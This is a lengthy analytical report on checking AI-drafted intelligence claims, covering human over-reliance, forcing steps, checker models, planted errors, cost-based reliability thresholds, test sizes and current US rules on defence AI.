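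Written reasons from the AI are a poor substitute for showing the analyst the relevant source text. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that people followed wrong advice more often when the AI explained its reasoning in text, while highlighting parts of the material had no significant effect on this. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model's explanations changed how much people relied on its predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate overall. An agency would probably do better to show the analyst the line about covered trucks than to have the model write a paragraph on why the trucks must contain launchers.

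### Judging before seeing the answer

Another way to raise d is to require analysts to answer the question before they see the model's answer, so that they have something to compare it with. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can continue.

Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested three such steps on 199 people, who had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion or had to click a button to see it. The researchers analysed the three designs as one group, and a later comparison found no significant differences between them.

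| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were forced to think answered correctly more than three times as often as those who weren't, but still much less often than people who had no AI. Across all questions, forcing people to think made almost no difference to their success, so they must also have rejected some good advice.

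People may also resist the extra step. Participants rated the designs with a forcing step as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when the system was wrong. An agency that chooses tools based on analysts' preferences could therefore pick a less safe one.

Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long each design took, but the time model gives a rough estimate. To judge a claim first, the analyst has to establish it by hand, so doing this for all 40 claims in the brigade report would take as long as working without AI. Judging only the five claims on which the assessment rests first would take 30 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for ordinary checks.

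An analyst may also find it hard to give up his own first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a study of only 27 people, reports that the more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's, even after adjusting for whether the person or the AI was right.

An easier step is to ask the analyst a question about the draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the accompanying draft. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would change if a key step were different, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not add to mental effort. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse. In interviews, users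 considered the what-if question more helpful, so preference was again a poor guide to what worked. The brigade's analyst might be asked what the draft assumes about the fuel.

### Confidence scores and abstention

Under full verification, analysts spend as much time on a claim the model copied from a clear report as on one it guessed. With abstention, the system passes them only the claims that are likely to be wrong. It scores each claim, for instance from the probabilities the model assigns to the words or from how often the model gives the same answer when asked several times, and passes on those below a cut-off. This reduces the number of checks, as long as analysts don't also check the other claims.

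The numbers below are invented, for a model that makes 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong.

| Share of claims the model answers | Wrong claims among them | Error rate | Wrong claims among those passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5% | – |
| 90% | 30 | 3.3% | 20 of 100 |
| 80% | 20 | 2.5% | 30 of 200 |
| 50% | 5 | 1% | 45 of 500 |

The first 100 claims people check contain 20 errors, and the next 100 contain only ten, so each further reduction in the error rate requires more checks than the one before.

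The scores don't have to be well calibrated for abstention to work. If a model's confidence is 20 percentage points too high for every claim, the doubtful claims still have the lowest scores, and an agency can set the cut-off from old cases. It matters more whether the scores separate right claims from wrong ones. If invented convoys score as high as real ones, withholding the lowest-scoring tenth of claims removes only about a tenth of the errors. Abstention also doesn't help when the model leaves out evidence, because a missing sentence has no score.

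An analyst who receives a doubtful claim should probably see the question and the sources before he sees the model's guess. If the system shows him the guess along with the claim, he may become certain of a doubtful answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI withheld an answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult an AI withheld one far less often, even when they could win or lose ten cents on each answer. AI advice also nearly doubled people's confidence.

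### A second model as the checker

A model can check claims much faster than a person can. A program splits the draft into claims, gives each claim and its source to a checking model, and sends an analyst the claims that the model rejects.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker of this kind on published AI research. The researchers inserted 90 mistakes into papers, and the checker found 60% of them. It did better on formulas (67%) than on ordinary text (56%). In 60 unaltered papers, people confirmed 263 of its 316 flags (83%) as real mistakes. Those papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each, and false alarms would be a larger share of the flags in drafts with fewer mistakes.

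Some errors never reach the checking model because the program that splits the text into claims leaves them out. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined one such program, which missed at least one fact in 62 of 100 AI-written Google search summaries. An analyst who sees no flag on a sentence may assume that it passed the check, even if it was never checked.

One improvement is to use several checkers. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a system that breaks each claim into parts and has more than one independent reader check each part. It combines their answers by a fixed rule that limits how much any single answer can change the verdict. It also stores the answers and passages so that a person can trace the result. This protects against a mistake by one reader but not against a mistake that the readers share.

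Models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

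Two newer papers support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. For human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

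These tests probably overstate how often a checking model would share the drafting model's errors. Most of them asked models to answer without a source, and models trained on similar text will have learned similar misconceptions. A checking model given the intercept can compare the claim with it, though a garbled passage about the 12th and 21st Brigades could well mislead both models in the same way. The agency needs to know how often the checker misses the drafting model's errors, and agreement on multiple-choice questions does not measure that.

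A checking model can also defer to false output from another tool. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of them false. False notes that the code contained a safeguard reduced the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes. False warnings that a safeguard was missing never significantly reduced accuracy. Given such a warning, the models tended to search the code for the safeguard and find it.

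Rewording the prompt did not reliably make the models more sceptical. Having a model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes the code contradicted, worked better. When the notes gave false reassurances, this raised one model's detection of real flaws from 54% to 66%. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. For an intelligence report, this suggests removing phrases such as "confirmed by two sources" before the claim goes to the checking model, or testing them as separate claims.

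### Random samples

Abstention and a second model both leave many claims that no person has looked at. The simplest way to estimate how many of these are wrong is to check a random sample. The sample has to be random because an analyst who picks suspicious-looking claims will overestimate the error rate, and one who picks easy claims will underestimate it.

Checking a sample of claims is more useful for estimating the error rate than for removing errors. If an analyst checks a sixth of the claims and catches 80% of the errors in them, he removes only about 13% of all the errors. But he can then estimate how many remain, which neither model can do for its own output. If he finds four errors in 200 claims, and he usually catches 80%, the true rate is probably nearer 2.5% than 2%. If he finds none in 100, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, even assuming he missed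 nothing. Because errors cluster, checking one claim from each of 100 reports gives a better estimate than checking 100 claims from two or three reports.

In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, a sample of a fifth of the 565 notes gave an error rate within four percentage points of the rate for the full set, though with a wide margin of uncertainty. The definition of an error mattered more. The share of notes with a flagged error ranged from 28 to 97%, depending on how strict the definition was. An agency therefore has to decide, before drawing the sample, whether writing "very likely" in place of "likely" counts as an error.

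An analyst could check some types of claims more often than others, such as every claim about warning signs but one in 20 about background, then weight the results when calculating the overall rate.

Having people check some claims that the checking model didn't flag also limits the damage when the model misses errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the American food-aid programme, where states have to keep payment errors below a target. With an AI that detected all the errors it was designed to find, 21 jurisdictions met the target if people reviewed only the flagged cases, and 27 did if people also reviewed some of the others. When the AI detected only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25.

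### Planted errors

All these calculations need a value for d, which agencies can measure by planting errors. Airport X-ray machines add pictures of weapons to the images of real bags, then show the screener whether he caught them. For intelligence, a program would alter a few claims in a draft before the analyst checks it, keep a list of the changes, and reverse them afterwards.

If an analyst finds 40 of 50 planted errors, his catch rate is about 80%, and likely between 67% and 89%. At that rate, if he also found eight real errors, the draft probably contained about ten, so he missed about two.

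Planting errors may also raise d, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Planting four errors per 100 claims raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, and the feedback reminds the analyst that errors exist. It is uncertain whether this works for text.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the model's real ones. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" is easier to catch than deleting "may" from "may indicate". The best errors to plant are ones that analysts have caught in the same model's earlier drafts. But these don't include the errors that everyone missed, so the measured catch rate will tend to be too high. A program can also plant an omission, for example by deleting the sentence about the annual exercise to see whether anyone asks about it.

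The main danger is that a planted falsehood gets into a real report. The program can restore the draft before release, but it can't correct a paragraph that a colleague has already copied from it. Old reports are safer to use, but the analyst must not be able to tell them from live ones.

### A batch of 1,000 claims

In an example with 25 reports of 40 claims each, 50 of the 1,000 claims are wrong. The drafting model first passes its 100 least certain claims to analysts, who catch 80% of the wrong claims they check. As in the table on abstention, 20 of these 100 claims are wrong, so the analysts find 16 and miss four.

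A checking model then examines the other 900 claims, which contain 30 errors. It flags 18 of the errors (60%) and 42 correct claims. The analysts check these 60 claims and confirm, on average, 14.4 of the 18 errors.

That leaves 840 claims without a flag, 12 of them wrong. The analysts check a random sixth, or 140 claims. On average, these contain two errors, and the analysts find 1.6 of them. They don't check the other 700 claims, which contain ten errors on average.

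In total the analysts make 300 checks, find 32 errors and leave 18. At four minutes per check, this takes 20 hours. Checking every claim would take about 67 hours and leave ten errors. If the analysts checked 300 claims at random, they would leave 38 errors.

This assumes that the checking model finds the drafting model's errors as easily as it finds errors made by people. If the two models share blind spots, it will find fewer. The table shows what happens if it finds 20% of the drafting model's errors, or none.

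| | Finds 60% | Finds 20% | Finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims passed on by the drafting model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claims flagged by the checking model | 60 | 48 | 42 |
| Claims in the random sample | 140 | 142 | 143 |
| Total human checks | 300 | 290 | 285 |
| Errors found | 32 | 24 | 20 |
| Surviving errors | 18 | 26 | 30 |

As the models' errors become more alike, more errors go undetected and the analysts have fewer flags to check. A manager who tracked only the number of flags would think the drafts were improving.

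Only the random sample could correct him, and it works slowly. In one batch, the analysts would find an average of 1.6 errors in the sample if the checking model caught 60% of errors, and 3.2 if it caught 20%, a difference too small to tell from chance. Over ten batches they would find about 16 or 32, and the difference would be fairly clear. Errors planted by a person would not reveal the problem, because the checking model may catch those and still miss the drafting model's own.

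The result also affects how much further checking is worth doing. If the checking model finds 60% of the errors, an analyst who goes on to check the 700 unread claims will spend nearly six hours per additional error found. If it finds 20%, he will spend about three. Either may be too long for a background paper but worthwhile for a warning that the brigade is about to move.

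## How a reliability threshold is set and shown to be met

Whether six hours of checking per error is worthwhile depends on how much harm the error would do, so an agency has to decide how good a model must be for each use. A reliability threshold is the level of performance a system must reach before analysts may use it for a stated task with a stated amount of checking. An example is "99% of claims correct when summarising the local press, with one claim in 20 checked". The percentage alone would not be a threshold, because it leaves out the task and the amount of checking.

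An agency could base the threshold on earlier research on automated aids, on how well analysts perform without AI, or on a test of whether analysts and AI together perform better than either alone. There is decent evidence on all three, but none of them covers the consequences of an error, so the agency has to assess those separately.

### A fixed accuracy figure

The best-known threshold is about 70% reliability, below which an automated aid is supposed to be worse than no aid. It comes from a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid, which gave 35 comparisons. They scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they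 did significantly worse and 0 if there was no clear difference, with a few scores of 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line through the scores, which crossed zero where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63 to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise using the size of each difference instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without those two, there would be no crossing point.

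Even if the figure were firm, it would not apply to written analysis. Most of the studies tested aids that either raise an alert or stay silent, and measured reliability as the share of all occasions on which the aid was right, including those when it was right to stay silent. A report has no such occasions to count. If 70% of the claims in a 40-claim report were right, 12 would be wrong, and the chance that the ten claims supporting the judgement were all right would be less than 3%, assuming independent errors. Wickens and Dixon also included only studies in which people could see all the raw data the aid used, which an analyst reading a summary of 10,000 intercepts can't do. Later work on complacency by Wickens and colleagues treats the errors of alerting systems separately from those of decision aids.

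A single accuracy figure is a poor guide even for alerts. One study that Rein and colleagues analysed tested two aids with students in a flight simulator. Each aid was right 60% of the time. The first caught every problem but also raised an alarm 80% of the time when nothing was wrong. The second never raised a false alarm but caught only 20% of the problems. Students did significantly worse with the first aid than with no aid, while the second made no significant difference.

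The figure also depends on which cases the tester counts. Rein and colleagues tested whether the Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers of possible collisions, was good enough to show to more controllers. Its reliability was above 72%, clearly good enough, when they gave it credit for not warning about every pair of aircraft that passed at a moderate distance, but below 39%, clearly too low, when they gave it no credit for not warning.

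An agency may not be able to count on analysts to ignore a poor aid. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect…*, people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better without it.

### Equality with the human baseline

It seems fairer to require the machine to do as well as the people it helps. The human baseline is how well analysts do the same task without the machine, and agencies seldom measure it. The best evidence comes from Canada, where Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. Each forecast had a numerical probability in the analysts' internal drafts, and experts from outside the unit determined what had happened.

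The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The published figures imply that the predicted events happened in either 40% or 60% of cases, so always giving the more common answer would have been right only about 60% of the time. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard and important questions. An adjustment that turned a stated 75% into 90%, and 90% into certainty, cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

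A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), collected 3,622 forecasts, of which the researchers could score 2,013. Mandel and Barnes again found that the analysts were very well calibrated, with some underconfidence. The analysts were as skilled on key judgements as on other forecasts, which counts against the objection that easy topics had inflated their scores.

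This is a more demanding baseline than critics of intelligence agencies might expect, but an agency can't just copy 94% into a contract. The figure describes forecasts, and no comparable figure exists for summaries, translations or lists of unit numbers. It also reflects the work of an organisation, because managers reviewed the Canadian forecasts and analysts usually consulted other experts while drafting. It should therefore be compared with a model's output after people have checked it. A model that matched the analysts before any checking would have done something harder than they did.

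A test of ordinary size can't establish equality either, because a model that gets 94 of 100 old forecasts right could have a true rate from about 88 to 97%.

A larger test would not solve the problem of shared errors. If 50 analysts each get 1% of their claims wrong, they mostly get different claims wrong, and one may notice another's mistake. If all 50 use the same model, the same false claim about the brigade may appear in many of their reports, and a commander who reads three of them will think he has three confirmations. An agency that issues five times as many reports at the old error rate also issues five times as many errors. The human level of reliability may also be the wrong threshold for the task. A press digest need not be as reliable as a reviewed forecast, while a warning of war may need to be more reliable.

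### Analyst and machine against either alone

A stricter test is whether people and AI together perform better than both people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured all three. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores.

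On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average person to about the 74th percentile of those working without AI. But the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23), which would put it at about the 41st percentile of the better one's scores.

The average conceals a split. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI helped (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One research group had run the same experiment on several tasks, and two of them illustrate this:

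| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. For example, people who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had no good way to judge when the AI was wrong.

Most of those experiments predate today's language models, so the same team repeated the work on generative AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had measured the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked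 only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain. The pattern is more certain because the team had already found it in their earlier work, which they did by hand.

Other researchers think these experiments underrate the combination of human and AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants in any condition whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people can't learn when to trust the AI. In studies that offered the AI's explanations without feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (g = 0.3), although that estimate rests on 24 comparisons and its interval includes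 zero. No study had deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. An agency could test the idea quickly by planting errors, which give an analyst feedback within the hour, whereas the outcome of a real forecast may not be known for a year.

The hotel review team fails the "better than either alone" threshold, but removing the person from such a team could be a mistake in intelligence because average accuracy treats all errors alike, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. Where rare errors are extremely harmful, it may be worth keeping a person who lowers average accuracy slightly but catches the worst errors. The bird team meets the threshold but still gets one bird in ten wrong, and whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of those errors.

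### A threshold from consequences

Let C be the cost of an undetected error, in minutes of analyst time. Checking a claim takes v minutes. The check pays off only if the claim is wrong, which has probability p, and the checker notices, which has probability d. It then saves C minutes. The average saving is p·d·C, so a check is worth making when

p·d·C > v

and the agency may drop the check once the error rate falls below

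v/(d·C)

Suppose a check takes four minutes and catches 80% of errors. If an undetected error wastes two hours, because a colleague later has to trace a wrong date and correct a background paper, the threshold is 4 minutes/(0.8 × 120 minutes), or about 4%. If an undetected error wastes 200 hours, the threshold is 4 minutes/(0.8 × 12,000 minutes), or about 0.04%.

Checking a claim takes four minutes. If a model gets 1% of its claims wrong, roughly the rate that companies report for everyday questions, each check saves on average one minute in the background paper and 96 minutes in the expensive report. Whether the model is reliable enough to go unchecked therefore depends on the report. It is reliable enough for the background paper, but its error rate is about 24 times too high for the expensive report.

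If checkers catch only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the formula's threshold doubles, to about 0.08% in the expensive case. It rises because a poor check is worth less, not because errors are more tolerable. With stakes this high, the sensible response is to improve the check or add a second checker.

It also leaves open whether to use the machine at all. With a 1% error rate and four-minute checks, the analyst writing 40 claims on the brigade saved about 63 minutes compared with working by hand, or 1.6 minutes per claim. The time saved has to outweigh the harm from any extra errors that survive checking. If each extra error is as bad as losing two hours of work, the machine is worth using as long as the checked report's surviving error rate is no more than 1.3 percentage points above that of a report written by hand. If each is as bad as losing 200 hours, the limit falls to 0.013 points.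 Matching the human error rate therefore does matter for the most serious reports, because the time saved justifies almost no additional errors.

### When nobody can state the cost

For some errors, C can be estimated with simple arithmetic. Suppose a false claim about fuel convoys could lead the commander to put 500 soldiers on alert for eight hours, a loss of 4,000 soldier-hours. If one such claim in 20 has that effect, the average loss per false claim is 200 soldier-hours. This estimate is rough, but officers could sensibly debate it.

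They would find it much harder if the claim might lead to an air strike on the depot. A strike on the wrong building kills people, and a strike across a border may start a war. There is no accepted way to weigh those outcomes against an analyst's time. The probabilities are just as unclear, because a commander seldom acts on one sentence, and nobody knows how often a single false claim changes a decision. The person who skips the check saves four minutes, but any resulting harm may fall on soldiers or villagers.

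An agency's rules on checking imply an upper limit on C even if the agency never states one. If it lets analysts skip four-minute checks when the error rate is 0.1% and checks catch 80% of errors, it is treating an undetected error as less harmful than losing 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours, of analyst time. Working backwards like this is useful because a general who can't put a figure on the harm from a mistaken strike can probably say that it is worse than losing two weeks of an analyst's time.

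An agency can instead set the threshold by deciding how often it can tolerate an error. Suppose it issues 50 warnings a year, each resting on ten important claims, and decides that it can accept one error getting past its checkers in a decade. That is one in 5,000 claims, or 0.02%. If people check every claim and catch 80% of the errors, the model's own error rate must be no higher than 0.1%. The agency must still judge what is tolerable, but a commander can discuss that judgement without putting a price on a life.

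### Weighing false alarms and misses separately

So far C has been a single number, but a warning tool can make two kinds of error. It can warn of a move that isn't coming, or fail to warn when the brigade drives to the border. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, studied software that looked for military targets alongside the operator of a simulated drone. They explain that the setting at which such software raises an alert determines the balance between misses and false alarms. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms.

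The right threshold for a warning depends on how bad it is to miss a move compared with raising a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the tool should warn whenever the chance of a move is above 5%. At exactly 5%, it would raise 19 false alarms for each correct warning, so the harm from the false alarms would equal the harm of the miss it prevents. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the tool should warn only when a move is more likely than not.

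The tool with the higher overall accuracy can be the worse choice. If brigades move in ten of 1,000 two-week periods, a tool that catches nine of the moves and gives false alarms in 99 of the other 990 periods is right 90% of the time, while a tool that never warns is right 99% of the time. If one missed move does as much harm as 19 false alarms, the first tool's mistakes do as much harm as 118 false alarms and the silent tool's as much as 190. The first tool is clearly better, but only one in 12 of its warnings is true, so the commander may start to ignore them. Air traffic controllers generally felt that the Conflict Probe of 2012 gave too many needless alerts, which is one reason Rein and colleagues were testing it.

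Leaving evidence out of a written summary is the equivalent of a miss and needs its own threshold and calculation. Rereading the twelve reports on the brigade takes an hour. If rereading finds 80% of omissions and an omission would waste 200 hours, rereading is worthwhile when the chance of an important omission is above about 0.6%. If an omission would waste only two hours, the chance would have to be above 62%. Somebody should therefore reread the sources for a warning, but hardly ever for a background paper.

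An agency should settle these weights before anything goes wrong. Mandel and Barnes describe the pressure on intelligence agencies to change their tolerance for false positives and false negatives in response to the latest failure. A tool tuned after a missed attack will give too many warnings, and after an embarrassing false alarm someone will tune it to give fewer.

### How many claims a test needs

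Suppose the agency has set maximum error rates of 4% for background papers and 0.04% for warnings, and now has to show that a model meets them. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance that N independent test claims contain no error is (1 − p)^N. Statisticians usually want to be 95% sure, so they find the error rate that would produce an error-free result only 5% of the time, which is very nearly 3/N.

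The same rule also gives how many claims must be tested to show that a threshold is met. The 4% threshold requires about 72 claims without an error, and the 0.04% threshold requires about 7,200. An analyst could check 72 claims in an afternoon, but 7,200 would take 480 hours, or twelve working weeks.

Those test sizes are optimistic, because testers miss errors too. If they catch 80% of errors, the tests must grow to 90 and 9,000 claims. A model that makes one error can still pass, but the tests must then grow to about 114 and 11,400 claims, even if testers catch every error.

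A model that only just meets the threshold will also nearly always fail the test. A model whose true error rate is half the 0.04% limit has about a 22% chance of getting through 7,200 claims without an error. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is only 74%. An agency therefore has to either buy a model far better than it needs or pay for a bigger test that allows a few errors.

The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Errors cluster within reports, so the test is weaker if the agency takes the 7,200 claims from 180 reports of 40 claims each, as it naturally might. In the extreme case, where the claims in a report are all right or all wrong together, the agency has tested only 180 separate things. Finding no errors would then show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%, which is 40 times the threshold. Actual clustering lies between this extreme and full independence,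 so the agency should take the claims from as many reports as possible.

### What undermines the proof

Every calculation above assumes that somebody knows the right answers. Even with hindsight, Mandel and Barnes could not clearly determine the outcome of about 20% of the forecasts with numerical probabilities, usually because the analyst had worded the prediction too loosely. When two experts independently judged the same 50 forecasts, they agreed on 90%. A test can't detect an error rate of 0.04% if the answer key is doubtful in one case out of ten. A perfect model would appear to fail, and the testers would be tempted to resolve each dispute in the model's favour.

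*Assessing Estimative Accuracy* argues that scoring intelligence estimates, including judgements about present facts as well as predictions, is more feasible and more desirable than people in the field usually assume. This seems right for the simplest claims. Anyone can check whether a cited report says the 12th Brigade or the 21st. More important claims tend to be harder to score. For example, whether a brigade was "preparing to move" may remain arguable for years.

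A clean run of 7,200 claims is evidence only about the model, instructions and search system that produced it. Suppliers often replace commercial models, and an agency may change its search system. Strictly, each change resets N to zero. An agency can save some work by running the old and new versions on the same documents and checking the claims on which they differ. This works only if the agency can keep the old version running, and it won't reveal errors that both versions make.

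The most serious problem is that material in the field may not resemble the test set. Suppose the model has an error rate of 0.04% on the kinds of report in the test, but a tenth of what it processes in use is of a kind the test left out, such as radio traffic in a dialect, and it gets 5% of its claims about that material wrong. Its overall error rate is then 0.54%, about 13 times the threshold, even though the original test was sound. The unfamiliar material is also unlikely to arrive at random. An army that is about to move may change its call signs and radio habits, so the model would perform worst when the commander most needs it.

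The Conflict Probe shows how much the choice of test cases matters even without an enemy. Rein and colleagues concluded that working air traffic controllers would have to help choose the test encounters, because engineers could make the software look good or bad by changing which ones counted. Analysts and commanders would likewise have to help choose the test cases for an intelligence model.

Continued sampling after the model enters use guards against much of this. In the example above, 1,000 randomly chosen claims from the field would contain about five errors on average, compared with 0.4 if the model were still performing as it did in the test. Analysts would probably notice the difference, but doing so would take them about 67 hours, and by then some of the errors would have reached their readers.

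### Which tasks to hand over

Officials usually divide the work by how much thought it seems to need. The CIA says its AI coworkers will help people with basic tasks, Defense One reports. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* says the core of analysis is "sensemaking", which includes judging between competing interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent. The managers SCSP studied in 2024 had made a similar distinction when they limited the models to narrow uses.

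This division protects the work that is hardest to check, which is a good reason for it, but it is a poor guide to the consequences of an error. Summarising counts as a basic task, yet a summary that omits the brigade's annual exercise can mislead a commander as badly as a faulty judgement. Suggesting an alternative hypothesis counts as "thinking", yet a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes of the analyst's time. Managers also have to rewrite a list of permitted tasks whenever the models improve, whereas a threshold based on consequences can stay the same until a model meets it.

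The experiments give some support for dividing the work between person and machine in advance, instead of having both do the whole task and letting the person decide. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tried this, and they showed a small average gain over the better of the two working alone, which could have been chance. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, though Vaccaro and colleagues call that finding exploratory. For the brigade, the model might search the files and list every mention of fuel, while the analyst decides what the fuel is for.

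The table combines these factors in an example with invented costs, where every check takes four minutes and catches 80% of errors. The required reliability is the share of claims that must be right before analysts may stop checking every claim. An agency would have to use its own numbers and add a separate threshold for omissions.

| Task | Cost of an undetected error | Required reliability | Error-free test claims | Amount of checking |
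|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting documents for an analyst to read | 30 minutes | 83% | 18 | None beyond reading the documents |
| Background summary for other analysts | 2 hours | 96% | 72 | A random sample, once the model qualifies |
| Unit names and dates for a shared database | 20 hours | 99.6% | 720 | Every entry until the model qualifies, then a random sample |
| Warning that a brigade is about to move | 200 hours | 99.96% | 7,200 | Every claim, and the sources reread for omissions |
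| Identifying a target for a strike | No agreed figure | No figure is high enough | No practical number | Every claim against the original source, by two people working separately |

A model that gets 1% of its claims wrong would meet the limits in the first two rows of the table. The only open-source intelligence system with a published error rate gets 4% wrong, which is almost exactly the limit for background summaries. Both rates are far above the limit in the third row, so on present evidence an agency that fills a shared database with a model's output should have people check every entry, even though copying unit names out of a report looks like the simplest task.

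## What official rules require, and how false or missed intelligence got through

The main American and British rules on AI in defence and intelligence don't set a minimum reliability for models. Most require testing, and some require a label on AI-written material, but each agency or project decides how often a model may be wrong. An agency will hold a model to 99.96% reliability for warnings only if somebody with authority sets that figure.

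### The Pentagon and the White House

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January in a memorandum from the secretary, Pete Hegseth. The department must be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers", along with contracting and hiring. He creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

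He comes closest to requiring accuracy with an order to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. That passage is about ideological "tuning" that might stop a model from answering truthfully, so a model could presumably meet the benchmarks and still confuse the 12th Brigade with the 21st. The memorandum has no rule on human review or labelling. Officials will base future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. Usage is easy to count, but people can use a system heavily without checking its output.

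If they were assigned to the work, three analysts could do the 480 hours of checking needed to qualify a model for warnings in 30 days. But they would have to repeat the checking for every new model, and the same 30 days also has to cover security approval and installation.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It requires them to test their AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This definition is familiar in engineering, but someone still has to state the requirement and the conditions. For the brigade, the requirement might be that 99.96% of claims are correct, and the conditions might be summarising radio intercepts in two languages.

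One clause requires agencies to make sure that no supplier can materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Its main purpose is to stop companies from cutting off the armed forces, but it also gives agencies the chance to repeat their tests before they accept a new version.

The White House also gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review. For this task, the Secretary acts through the director of the National Security Agency. The methods might include pass marks, but parts of them may be classified. The memorandum itself gives no accuracy figure and doesn't require anyone to check or label a model's output.

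### The intelligence agencies

The agencies' own directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more specific. Signed in the last days of the Biden administration, it requires agencies to test their AI continually or at intervals they choose, to detect unexpected changes in performance. They must also audit it, register each model and, as far as practicable, keep its outputs traceable to its inputs. Staff remain responsible for any analysis they derive from AI and must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings when appropriate. However, the directive doesn't require anyone to compare each claim with its source.

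Agencies must also tell recipients, "such as through a watermark", when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. The rule clearly covers a model that drafts a report on the brigade. It is less clear whether a model that only chose the twelve reports the analyst read has "substantially influenced" the data, though its selection could affect the conclusion just as much.

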